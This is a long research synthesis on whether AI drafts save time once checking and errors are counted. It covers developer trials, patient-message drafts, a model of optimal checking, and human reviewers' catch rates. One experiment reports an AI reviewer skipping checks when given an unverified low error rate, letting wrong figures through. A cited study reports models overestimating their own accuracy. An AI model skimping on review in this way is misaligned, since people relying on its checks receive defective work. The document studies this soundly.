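Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output and about 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Developers therefore often spent time specifying, waiting and checking without getting anything they could use. The share of tasks the model got right may differ from 44%, because a task could involve many suggestions.

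Lijo reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data. That figure is the proportional change on a typical task, while the slowdown in total hours was 24%. Under a stricter method for small samples, the interval around the 19% just includes zero, so sixteen developers are too few to be sure that AI slowed this group down at all. Since each developer did each task only once, nobody can say how often AI helped, and Lijo calculates that anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks would be consistent with the data.

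A follow-up that METR began in August 2025 gave more favourable results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

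Becker and colleagues consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. The time records were unreliable too, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running.

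METR has since tried other methods, which give larger estimates but rely on weaker comparisons. In a February note, METR (2026) describes having a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an engineer without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher who did the analysis treats them as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. People may give an agent jobs they would never have done by hand, and the time those jobs would have taken without AI doesn't count as time saved.

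In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the original trial had misjudged their own speed.

The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speedup. This shows that a better model can save a skilled person a lot of time over an older one, but the experiment didn't compare either model with working by hand.

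### Drafted replies to patients

Many American hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now have a model draft the replies. These replies are a useful contrast because each one is short and a clinician decides what to send.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 clinicians at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response time was 331 seconds with a draft, about 7% less than the 355 seconds without one. The clinicians chose which drafts to use, so part of the difference may be because drafts were more usable for easy messages.

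Even if the whole 24 seconds is a real saving, clinicians would lose it by spending six seconds on each rejected draft, because they rejected about four drafts for each one they used. The system also drafted answers to every message, although 80% of messages never received a reply. Clinicians who opened those messages saw extra text that saved them no time.

Other hospitals had similar experiences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one, 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average and spent as long reading and writing messages as before, but they reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. In a third, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A hospital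 might reasonably keep a tool that makes the work less tiring, but it shouldn't expect the tool to reduce staff hours.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a July 2026 analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which compared model-written replies with those the clinicians wrote. The model's drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. When a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, the draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

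Fixing that draft took one short question, but the draft didn't help the physician work out what to ask. The Dartmouth team concludes that editing can take longer than writing, although it measured how much text needed changing, not how long the changes took. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a physician who has to change 75% of a draft may be better off starting from scratch, and guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of the text. That threshold amounts to a completion share of 70%, but like the programmers' figure, it is a guess. The researchers also adapted models to each physician's writing style, which reduced editing by 26%.

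### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long the task takes without AI. In GDPval, a draft replaces almost seven hours of work, so an expert can spend nearly two hours reviewing it and still save time. A reply to a patient takes about six minutes, and the clinician has to read the patient's message and think about it with or without a draft. The draft mainly saves typing time, and reading it uses up some of that.

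Expertise also shortens the time a task takes without AI. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects so well that they could often make a change without looking much up, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. They also relied on unwritten knowledge about the code, which they would have had to include in each request. Becker and colleagues think that developers working on new projects or in unfamiliar code could well have saved time with the same tools.

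People sometimes misjudge when to use a draft. The developers in the trial could have ignored the AI whenever they expected it to slow them down, so a group with accurate expectations should have lost almost no time. They used it because they thought it was helping. The New York clinicians were more selective about which drafts they used, but they couldn't choose which messages received one.

The studies also stop measuring time at different points. METR included the time developers spent on corrections after a colleague had reviewed their code. This averaged 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, although the difference could be due to chance. The consultants' time ended when they submitted an answer, whether or not it was correct. If METR had stopped at the same point, AI would have looked slightly better. GDPval's review time comes from experts comparing results for a benchmark,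 and a busy manager might read the same document much faster and miss more.

Most of these results come from older models. The consultants used GPT-4, the New York drafts date from 2023 and 2024, and METR's first trial used models from early 2025. Newer models reduce repair time and should help most on long tasks, where a failed draft used to waste hours. They help less with a six-minute reply, because a clinician still has to read even a perfect draft before sending it.

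## How much checking does a given error rate justify?

The break-even condition P + L + V + qR < H treats the checking time V as fixed and assumes the check finds every defect. In practice, a person decides when to stop checking, and stopping earlier lets more defects through. Lijo models this decision as a search that should continue as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute later.

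The approach is much older than generative AI. Lijo takes the mathematics from a theory of search that B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. Industrial engineers later applied similar reasoning to factories. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* builds on models that set an inspector's working speed by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors.

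### How long to keep looking

Let κ (the Greek letter kappa) be the average time it takes to find a defect when there is one. If the person searches steadily, with no better idea of where the defect is, V minutes of checking find it with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Suppose the online shop's developer asks a model for a program that imports a supplier's prices, and κ is 5 minutes. Five minutes of checking finds 63% of the defects, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%. Each additional five minutes finds 63% of the remaining defects, so it finds fewer than the previous five did.

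Search times in simple tasks follow this curve. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, Lee, Man and Chan (2019) had 28 students look for an X among 1,500 other letters through an on-screen magnifier. An exponential curve fitted the search times well, with a κ of about three minutes after an initial delay of nearly a minute. The curve may not fit as well when the task is reading code for a wrong assumption.

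A defect that the developer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes to deal with later, and c is larger than R. The expected cost of checking, repairs and later trouble is then

V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)c]

The chance that a draft has a defect and that V minutes of checking have missed it is q·e^(−V/κ). During the next minute, the developer finds such a defect with a probability of about 1/κ, which saves c − R minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as

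q·e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1

The developer should stop when the two sides are equal. At that point, the chance of a missed defect has fallen to

q† = κ/(c − R)

and the checking time that gets it there is κ ln(q/q†). If the error rate is below q† to begin with, checking costs more than it saves.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped defect takes 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with. The shop might spend that time refunding customers who paid a wrong price. The threshold q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to several error rates.

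| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The stakes matter as much as the error rate. If an escaped defect led to only 15 minutes of lost time, q† would be 100%, and checking wouldn't be worth the developer's time even if the model were wrong 30% of the time. If it led to 6,000 minutes of lost time instead of 600, the best checking time at a 30% error rate would rise from about 18 minutes to 29.

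### Why a better model first makes work faster, not cleaner

The share of drafts that reach customers with a defect, shown in the last column of the table, hardly changes. It is 0.85% whether the model is wrong 3% or 30% of the time, even though the better model produces a tenth as many defective drafts. With the better model, the developer checks for 6 minutes instead of 18, and the catch rate falls from 97% to 72%. Fewer defects reach customers only once the model's error rate drops below 0.85%. The developer then stops checking, so any further drop in the error rate reduces the share of defective drafts reaching customers by the same amount.

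This follows from the stopping rule, under which the developer checks until the chance of a missed defect falls to q†. That threshold depends on κ, c and R but not on the model's error rate, so a better model only reduces the checking needed to reach it.

Every tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same amount of checking time, about 2.3κ or 11.5 minutes here, as long as the rate stays above q†. For work with very high stakes, where even an error rate of one in a thousand justifies checking, going from 90% to 99% accuracy therefore saves the same time as going from 99% to 99.9%, although the first step raises a benchmark score much more.

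Making drafts easier to check improves the finished work. If the import program printed each price beside the supplier's original and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time at a 30% error rate would fall from 17.8 minutes to 10.7, and escaped defects would fall by half, to 0.42%. At a 1% error rate, the developer would check for about two minutes instead of one, because a short check would find enough defects to be worthwhile.

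Nobody has yet tested on real workers whether escaped defects stay level as models improve. The result also depends on the developer fixing the checking time in advance and using all of it. If the developer stops at the first defect found, defects escape under the best plan in 0.60% of drafts at a 30% error rate and 0.84% at 2%, so a better model leads to slightly more escaped defects.

### The cost of misjudging the error rate

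People have to base their checking time on what they believe the error rate is. A developer who has mostly used a model for short jobs could easily think that 3% of its drafts for longer jobs are wrong when the true figure is 30%, because models fail more often on longer jobs.

The developer checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8 and misses some defects that would have needed repair, so each import takes about 12 minutes less. But the share of drafts with an escaped defect rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, which costs about 46 minutes of later work per draft. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. In general, believing that drafts are m times more reliable than they are costs

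κ(m − 1 − ln m)

as long as the person still does some checking. The developer would see only the 12 minutes saved, because the loss comes later and often falls on someone else.

Trusting a model too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much. A developer who assumes a 30% error rate when the true rate is 3% spends about 11.5 extra minutes checking, but catching more defects reduces the net loss to 7 minutes. Lijo advises anyone unsure about a model to err towards distrust.

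Trusting a good model too much does limited damage. If the true error rate is 3% and the developer believes it is 0.3%, the developer skips the check. This loses only about 6 minutes per draft, because few drafts contain errors.

### How many clean drafts justify dropping the check

The developer should stop checking once the error rate is below q†, but has to estimate that rate from drafts that someone has examined. If the true rate were at the threshold of 0.85%, 352 drafts in a row would be free of defects only 5% of the time. After 352 clean audits in a row, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold. In general, this takes about 3/q† clean audits, so higher stakes, which lower q†, require more of them.

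A model with a true error rate of 0.5% is good enough to use unchecked here, but it would have only about a 17% chance of completing 352 audits without a defect. A developer who allowed for one defective draft would need about 560 audits.

The audits also have to be thorough. A six-minute check that catches 72% of defects would pass some bad drafts as clean, so 352 passes would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. That result would also apply to only one kind of task and one model. At ten price imports a week, 352 audits would take about eight months. By then the shop would probably have switched to a newer model and would have to start again. In practice, most small teams must choose between continuing to check and accepting a risk they haven't measured.

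### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of this model on AI reviewers, whose error rates and effort are easier to control than people's. The task was a one-page brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports the companies filed from July 2026, after the AI models' training data was collected, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

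Each draft had either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as a number with two digits swapped or one from the wrong period. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Its instructions said to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking everything therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. A program compared every finished brief with the filings. The experiment had 540 sessions, and Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run but did not register them with an outside body.

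When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup was the most productive, as the search model predicts, partly because the reviewer was good at guessing which line was wrong.

In another part, the instructions gave the true error rate and the reviewer chose how much to check. It checked more when the rate was higher, but in 96% of 120 reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it looked up every line in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it always did.

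A reviewer might reasonably check either every line of a short checklist or none. If each of nine lines is equally likely to be wrong, every lookup adds the same chance of finding the defect, so if one lookup is worth 3 minutes, all nine are. At the low error rates, the reviewer's skill at picking suspicious lines made a single lookup slightly better than checking everything or nothing, but Lijo estimates the gain at under one minute per draft at a 2% error rate and about four minutes at 5%.

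The most important result was that the reviewer checked too little when given a falsely low error rate. Lijo took 40 drafts, 30% of them defective, and ran the review twice, first giving the reviewer the true rate and then a rate of 3%. With the true rate, the reviewer checked thoroughly and no wrong figure got through. With the false rate, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Using the stated time values for checks and errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

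Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the error, and all the harm came from lines it never looked at.

Adding a warning to the instructions that claims about the drafter's record were unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo compares this with *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, in which earlier scores still influenced the models after they were told to disregard them. In research on AI code review that Lijo also cites, removing misleading information from the request worked where warning against it didn't. A team that uses an AI reviewer would do better to leave unmeasured claims about reliability out of its instructions.

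Lijo also planned to see how the reviewer handled natural mistakes, but the drafting model, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. By the clean-audit rule, that puts its error rate below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. The 2.1% limit is somewhat optimistic, because many of the briefs drew on the same filings. In 20 cases the reviewer had no information about the drafter, checked every line and found nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

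In this part of the experiment, anyone who applied the 70% default and assumed that three briefs in ten were wrong would have paid for a complete review of each one, when the measured error rate justified none. The low error rate also means that all the catch rates come from planted errors, which may be easier to spot than real ones. With at least one lookup, the reviewer caught figures from the wrong company 89% of the time, but other kinds of error only 44% to 67% of the time.

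Another AI reviewer might switch at a different point. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested when models act on their own judgment and when they pass a decision on. The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The accuracy they required before acting also varied widely and had little relation to those estimates.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Lijo's reviewer had exact costs in its instructions and largely did the arithmetic, which few human reviewers do. The closest human evidence comes from two studies of radiologists. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* (Fanshawe, 2015) reanalysed both. Each radiologist examined 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, after hearing that 30%, 50% or 73% were abnormal. They spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on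 each normal X-ray when they expected 30% to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%.

A false error rate also changes how hard people look, but the change is gradual. Fanshawe calculated that search times fit a simple rule, in which radiologists stop once the remaining chance of an abnormality falls to just under 20%. They would presumably use a much lower threshold with real patients. Lijo's model has a similar stopping rule.

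### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, but some drafts have more. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found at least one verified error in 177 of the 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from 142 recorded or scripted medical consultations. Those 177 notes contained roughly 265 distinct errors.

A second defect is harder to catch when the first is obvious. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked 60 people to find faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Participants found a hard-to-see face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% of the time when the picture also contained an easy one. After finding only the easy face, they stopped searching nearly four seconds sooner than people who had found nothing. A smaller test with 18 radiologists showed the same pattern,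 as detection fell from 69% to 50%. A developer who spots a crash in the import program may likewise fix it, feel that the check is complete and miss a rounding error further down.

The error rate is also hard to measure. In the scribes' notes it was 31%, close to the heuristic's 30%. But when Fox and colleagues used AI reviewers to verify each suspected error in a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how much proof the reviewers were told to require.

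A higher error rate justifies only a little more checking, because checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. With Lijo's numbers, an error rate of 28% justifies 17.5 minutes of checking and one of 97% justifies 23.7. The bigger problem is that a looser standard also changes what counts as a defect. If it adds mostly trivial faults, the average time lost to an escaped defect falls below 600 minutes. Anyone who uses the formula has to estimate q and c for the same set of defects.

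A more serious difficulty is that reviewers cannot find some defects, however carefully they read the output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors that appear in a document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can look up the citation but can find the missing precedent only by repeating the research, because nothing in the draft points to it.

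Suppose a quarter of the defects in a model's drafts are omissions of this kind. At a 30% error rate, 7.5% of drafts would go out with one no matter how long the developer spent reading them, about nine times the 0.85% in Lijo's example. A better model that made fewer of these omissions would then immediately reduce the number in the finished work. The claim that better models bring speed before quality therefore applies only to defects that a reviewer can find by reading the draft.

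Even visible defects vary in how long they take to find. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on 1,570 draft replies to patients. It found 0.69 errors per draft among those that clinicians had discarded and 0.27 among those they had used, so the clinicians were rejecting many of the bad drafts. But some subtle errors, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. A single κ cannot represent this variation, because the first few minutes of checking remove the obvious errors and leave those that take much longer to find.

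Lijo tried other search curves, in which defects become easier or harder to find as checking goes on. The logarithmic rule for checking time no longer held, and escaped defects varied with the error rate. But in all 12 comparisons, a person who trusted the model too much was at least as fast as a well-informed one and missed at least as many defects. In 11 of them, that person was strictly faster and missed more. The checking times from the formula are therefore only illustrative, but the warning about misplaced trust holds much more generally. Human attention may also fall as defects become rarer, which would make κ rise as the model improves.

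### When the person checking doesn't bear the cost

Lijo's developer counts all the time spent dealing with an escaped defect, including other people's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort to put into checking the result. The worker weighs their own effort and rewards, while the employer usually gains more from a success and loses more from a failure than the worker does.

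This leads to three ways of working: doing the task by hand, delegating it and checking, or delegating it without checking. A tiny difference in checking skill can move a worker from one to another, because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the amount delegated, so it is best to delegate everything or nothing. A penalty for heavy delegation makes the switch more gradual but doesn't remove the three ways of working.

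In their main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. If the worker delegates, catches a share φ of the bad drafts and redoes those by hand, the overall success rate is

0.65 + 0.35 × φ × 0.75

The worker has to catch at least 38% of the bad drafts to match the 75% they would achieve without AI. A worker who catches all of them reaches 91%.

A more accurate AI can lead to worse results. Huang and colleagues raised the AI's success rate by five percentage points and found that some quick workers with poor checking skills switched from doing the task by hand to delegating it without checking the output. Such a worker's success rate would fall from 75% to the AI's 70%. Lijo's model can't produce this outcome because it assumes the person has already decided to use the draft.

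The gap between worker and employer also changes Lijo's arithmetic. If the shop's developer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to a wrong price, the developer's threshold is 10% instead of 0.85%. At a 30% error rate, the developer will check for about five and a half minutes and let defects through in 10% of drafts. The shop then loses about 42 minutes per draft compared with the best checking time, even though the developer knows the error rate exactly. Telling the developer to be more careful wouldn't change the incentive. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking, where the employer can observe it, makes unchecked delegation less common.

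Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the expert diagnosis on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with AI help, while the AI alone matched it on 14. With AI help, the clinician took about a third less time and, by the model's estimate, caught only 9% of the AI's mistakes. The two-case drop with AI help could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as a demonstration of how to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model.

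## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

In Lijo's example, a developer facing a 30% error rate should check long enough to catch 97% of the defective drafts. In experiments, reviewers have mostly caught only a fifth to a half of the defects in a model's work when nothing visibly failed. Reviewers have removed far more errors when they could compare the draft with something else, such as a recording.

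### Physicians and drafted replies

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. The physicians read 18 simulated patient messages, each with a reply drafted by a model, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts (22%) were defective. On average, the physicians caught about a third of the defective drafts. Each defective draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician caught all four.

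According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one of the flawed drafts misspelled a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Only five physicians flagged the fourth, which gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

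Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each defective draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each defect, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the defect in place. A logged edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft.

A physician with the average catch rate would have sent two or three defective replies out of 18. Yet afterwards 90% of the physicians rated the drafts trustworthy, and 75% rated them safe to use.

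### Programmers and code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people do between receiving a draft and accepting it. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't cover. The instructions warned participants that the tests checked only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

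The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Those who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in their work. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence ratings wouldn't have identified the bad code. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people use such scales differently.

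Few of the misses came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory tests. In 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks they tested something specific to the assignment, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants overlooked that evidence in five cases and failed to repair the defect in four more.

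One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. But entering a $20 charge and a $20 refund would give a balance of $20 instead of zero. To catch the defect, a participant had to think of refunds, run a suitable example and know what the answer should be.

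Lijo's AI reviewer, by contrast, corrected every planted error on a line it looked up. In the search model from the previous section, people also see the defect whenever they look in the right place. The five overlooked results suggest that giving human reviewers more time is sometimes not enough for them to catch an error.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They ran additional checks equally often in both rounds, but in the second they more often recognised the defects their checks exposed. Suspicion may explain some of the gain, since one participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions".

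A visible failure may also have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits older research on attention, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and one more fix would have doubled the rate. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

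Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied a smaller unit of work, the assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers can use assertions to test whether a function works. In an online experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions, half of them wrong, written by OpenAI's older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

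One function in the material checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model's assertion should only have avoided comparing an item with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers. The assertion would therefore raise an error when the function correctly reported that two prices of $5 were close together.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-English explanations, which many tools supply with their code, gave no overall benefit. People were more confident with poor explanations than with none, and less accurate than with good ones.

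If 30 of 100 assertions were wrong, reviewers with these success rates would reject about 15 of them, along with 18 of the 70 correct ones. They would accept about 67 assertions, including 15 wrong ones. The review would lower the error rate from 30% to only 23%, and someone would have to deal with the 18 false alarms.

Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work from a record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

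### Wrong advice in medical diagnosis

A radiology experiment used almost exactly the error rate that "70% right" implies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the study, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 (30%) were wrong.

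The overall figures in the table combine the two success rates in the proportions of those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups did worse because they accepted most of the wrong suggestions and disagreed with about a fifth of the right ones. The most experienced radiologists did about as well as copying. Review by a person, even a specialist, therefore doesn't guarantee better results than the unreviewed draft.

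Sánchez points out that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The figures also don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

A smaller study in the same review does include that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The prompts lowered their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark from 71% to 39%. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening.

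*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial run in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

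The physicians who received unaltered advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 10 to 27). The group that received some wrong advice also scored lower on reasoning quality, at 73.3% compared with 84.9%.

These averages cover all six patients, but the advice was wrong for only three. If the whole unadjusted gap came from those three, accuracy on them would have been about 62%. This is much better than the radiologists did with wrong suggestions. However, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so some physicians may never have seen the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

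People may respond similarly to bad advice whatever its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In another trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

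### Where human review removes most errors

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from dictated medical notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes from two American health systems. Software turned each physician's dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made careful transcripts of the recordings and compared all three versions with them.

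The software made the errors, and some were dangerous. In one note, it replaced the transplant drug Rapamune with verapamil, a heart drug. Before anyone edited the notes, 63.6% had at least one clinically significant error, one that could plausibly affect the patient's future care. The share fell to 14.7% after transcriptionists edited the notes and to 7.8% after physicians signed them.

The transcriptionists made most of the improvement, reducing the number of significant errors from 468 to 41, a drop of 91%. The physicians then reduced it to 21, a drop of about half. Transcriptionists edit text for a living and can replay the recording. The physicians typically signed the text almost a day after it came back, and the transcriptionists had already corrected the easiest errors.

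*For the record*, a review of AI scribes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a real difference to AI-written notes. The figures support this for review by transcriptionists and physicians combined. But an AI scribe usually sends its draft straight to the clinician, so the result for physicians alone is the closer comparison.

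The table below compares the main results. The last column applies each catch rate to work in which 30% of drafts are defective.

| Study and reviewers | Defective drafts | Catch rate | Escaped defects at a 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues: physicians editing replies | 4 of 18 | 33% | 20% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: Python users, silent defects only | 2 of 6 | 39% | 18% |
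| Kaufman and Murali: programmers judging assertions | 5 of 10 | 49% | 15% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: radiologists | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46% | 16% to 24% |
| Zhou and colleagues: transcriptionists | 138 of 217 | 77% | 7% |
| Zhou and colleagues: physicians signing the notes | 32 of 217 | 47% | 16% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the catch rates, and the studies count success differently. The Python users had to notice the defect and fix it. The radiologists had to choose the right category, and some may have rejected a wrong suggestion but then chosen another wrong category. For the notes, the catch rate is the share of defective notes that had no significant errors left after editing.

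In Huang and colleagues' main example, a worker had to catch 38% of an AI's bad drafts just to match the quality of their own unaided work. The physicians editing replies caught a smaller share than that, and the Python users caught barely more. The threshold depends on how good the worker and the AI are, but reviewers like these can't turn work that is 70% right into work that is nearly always right.

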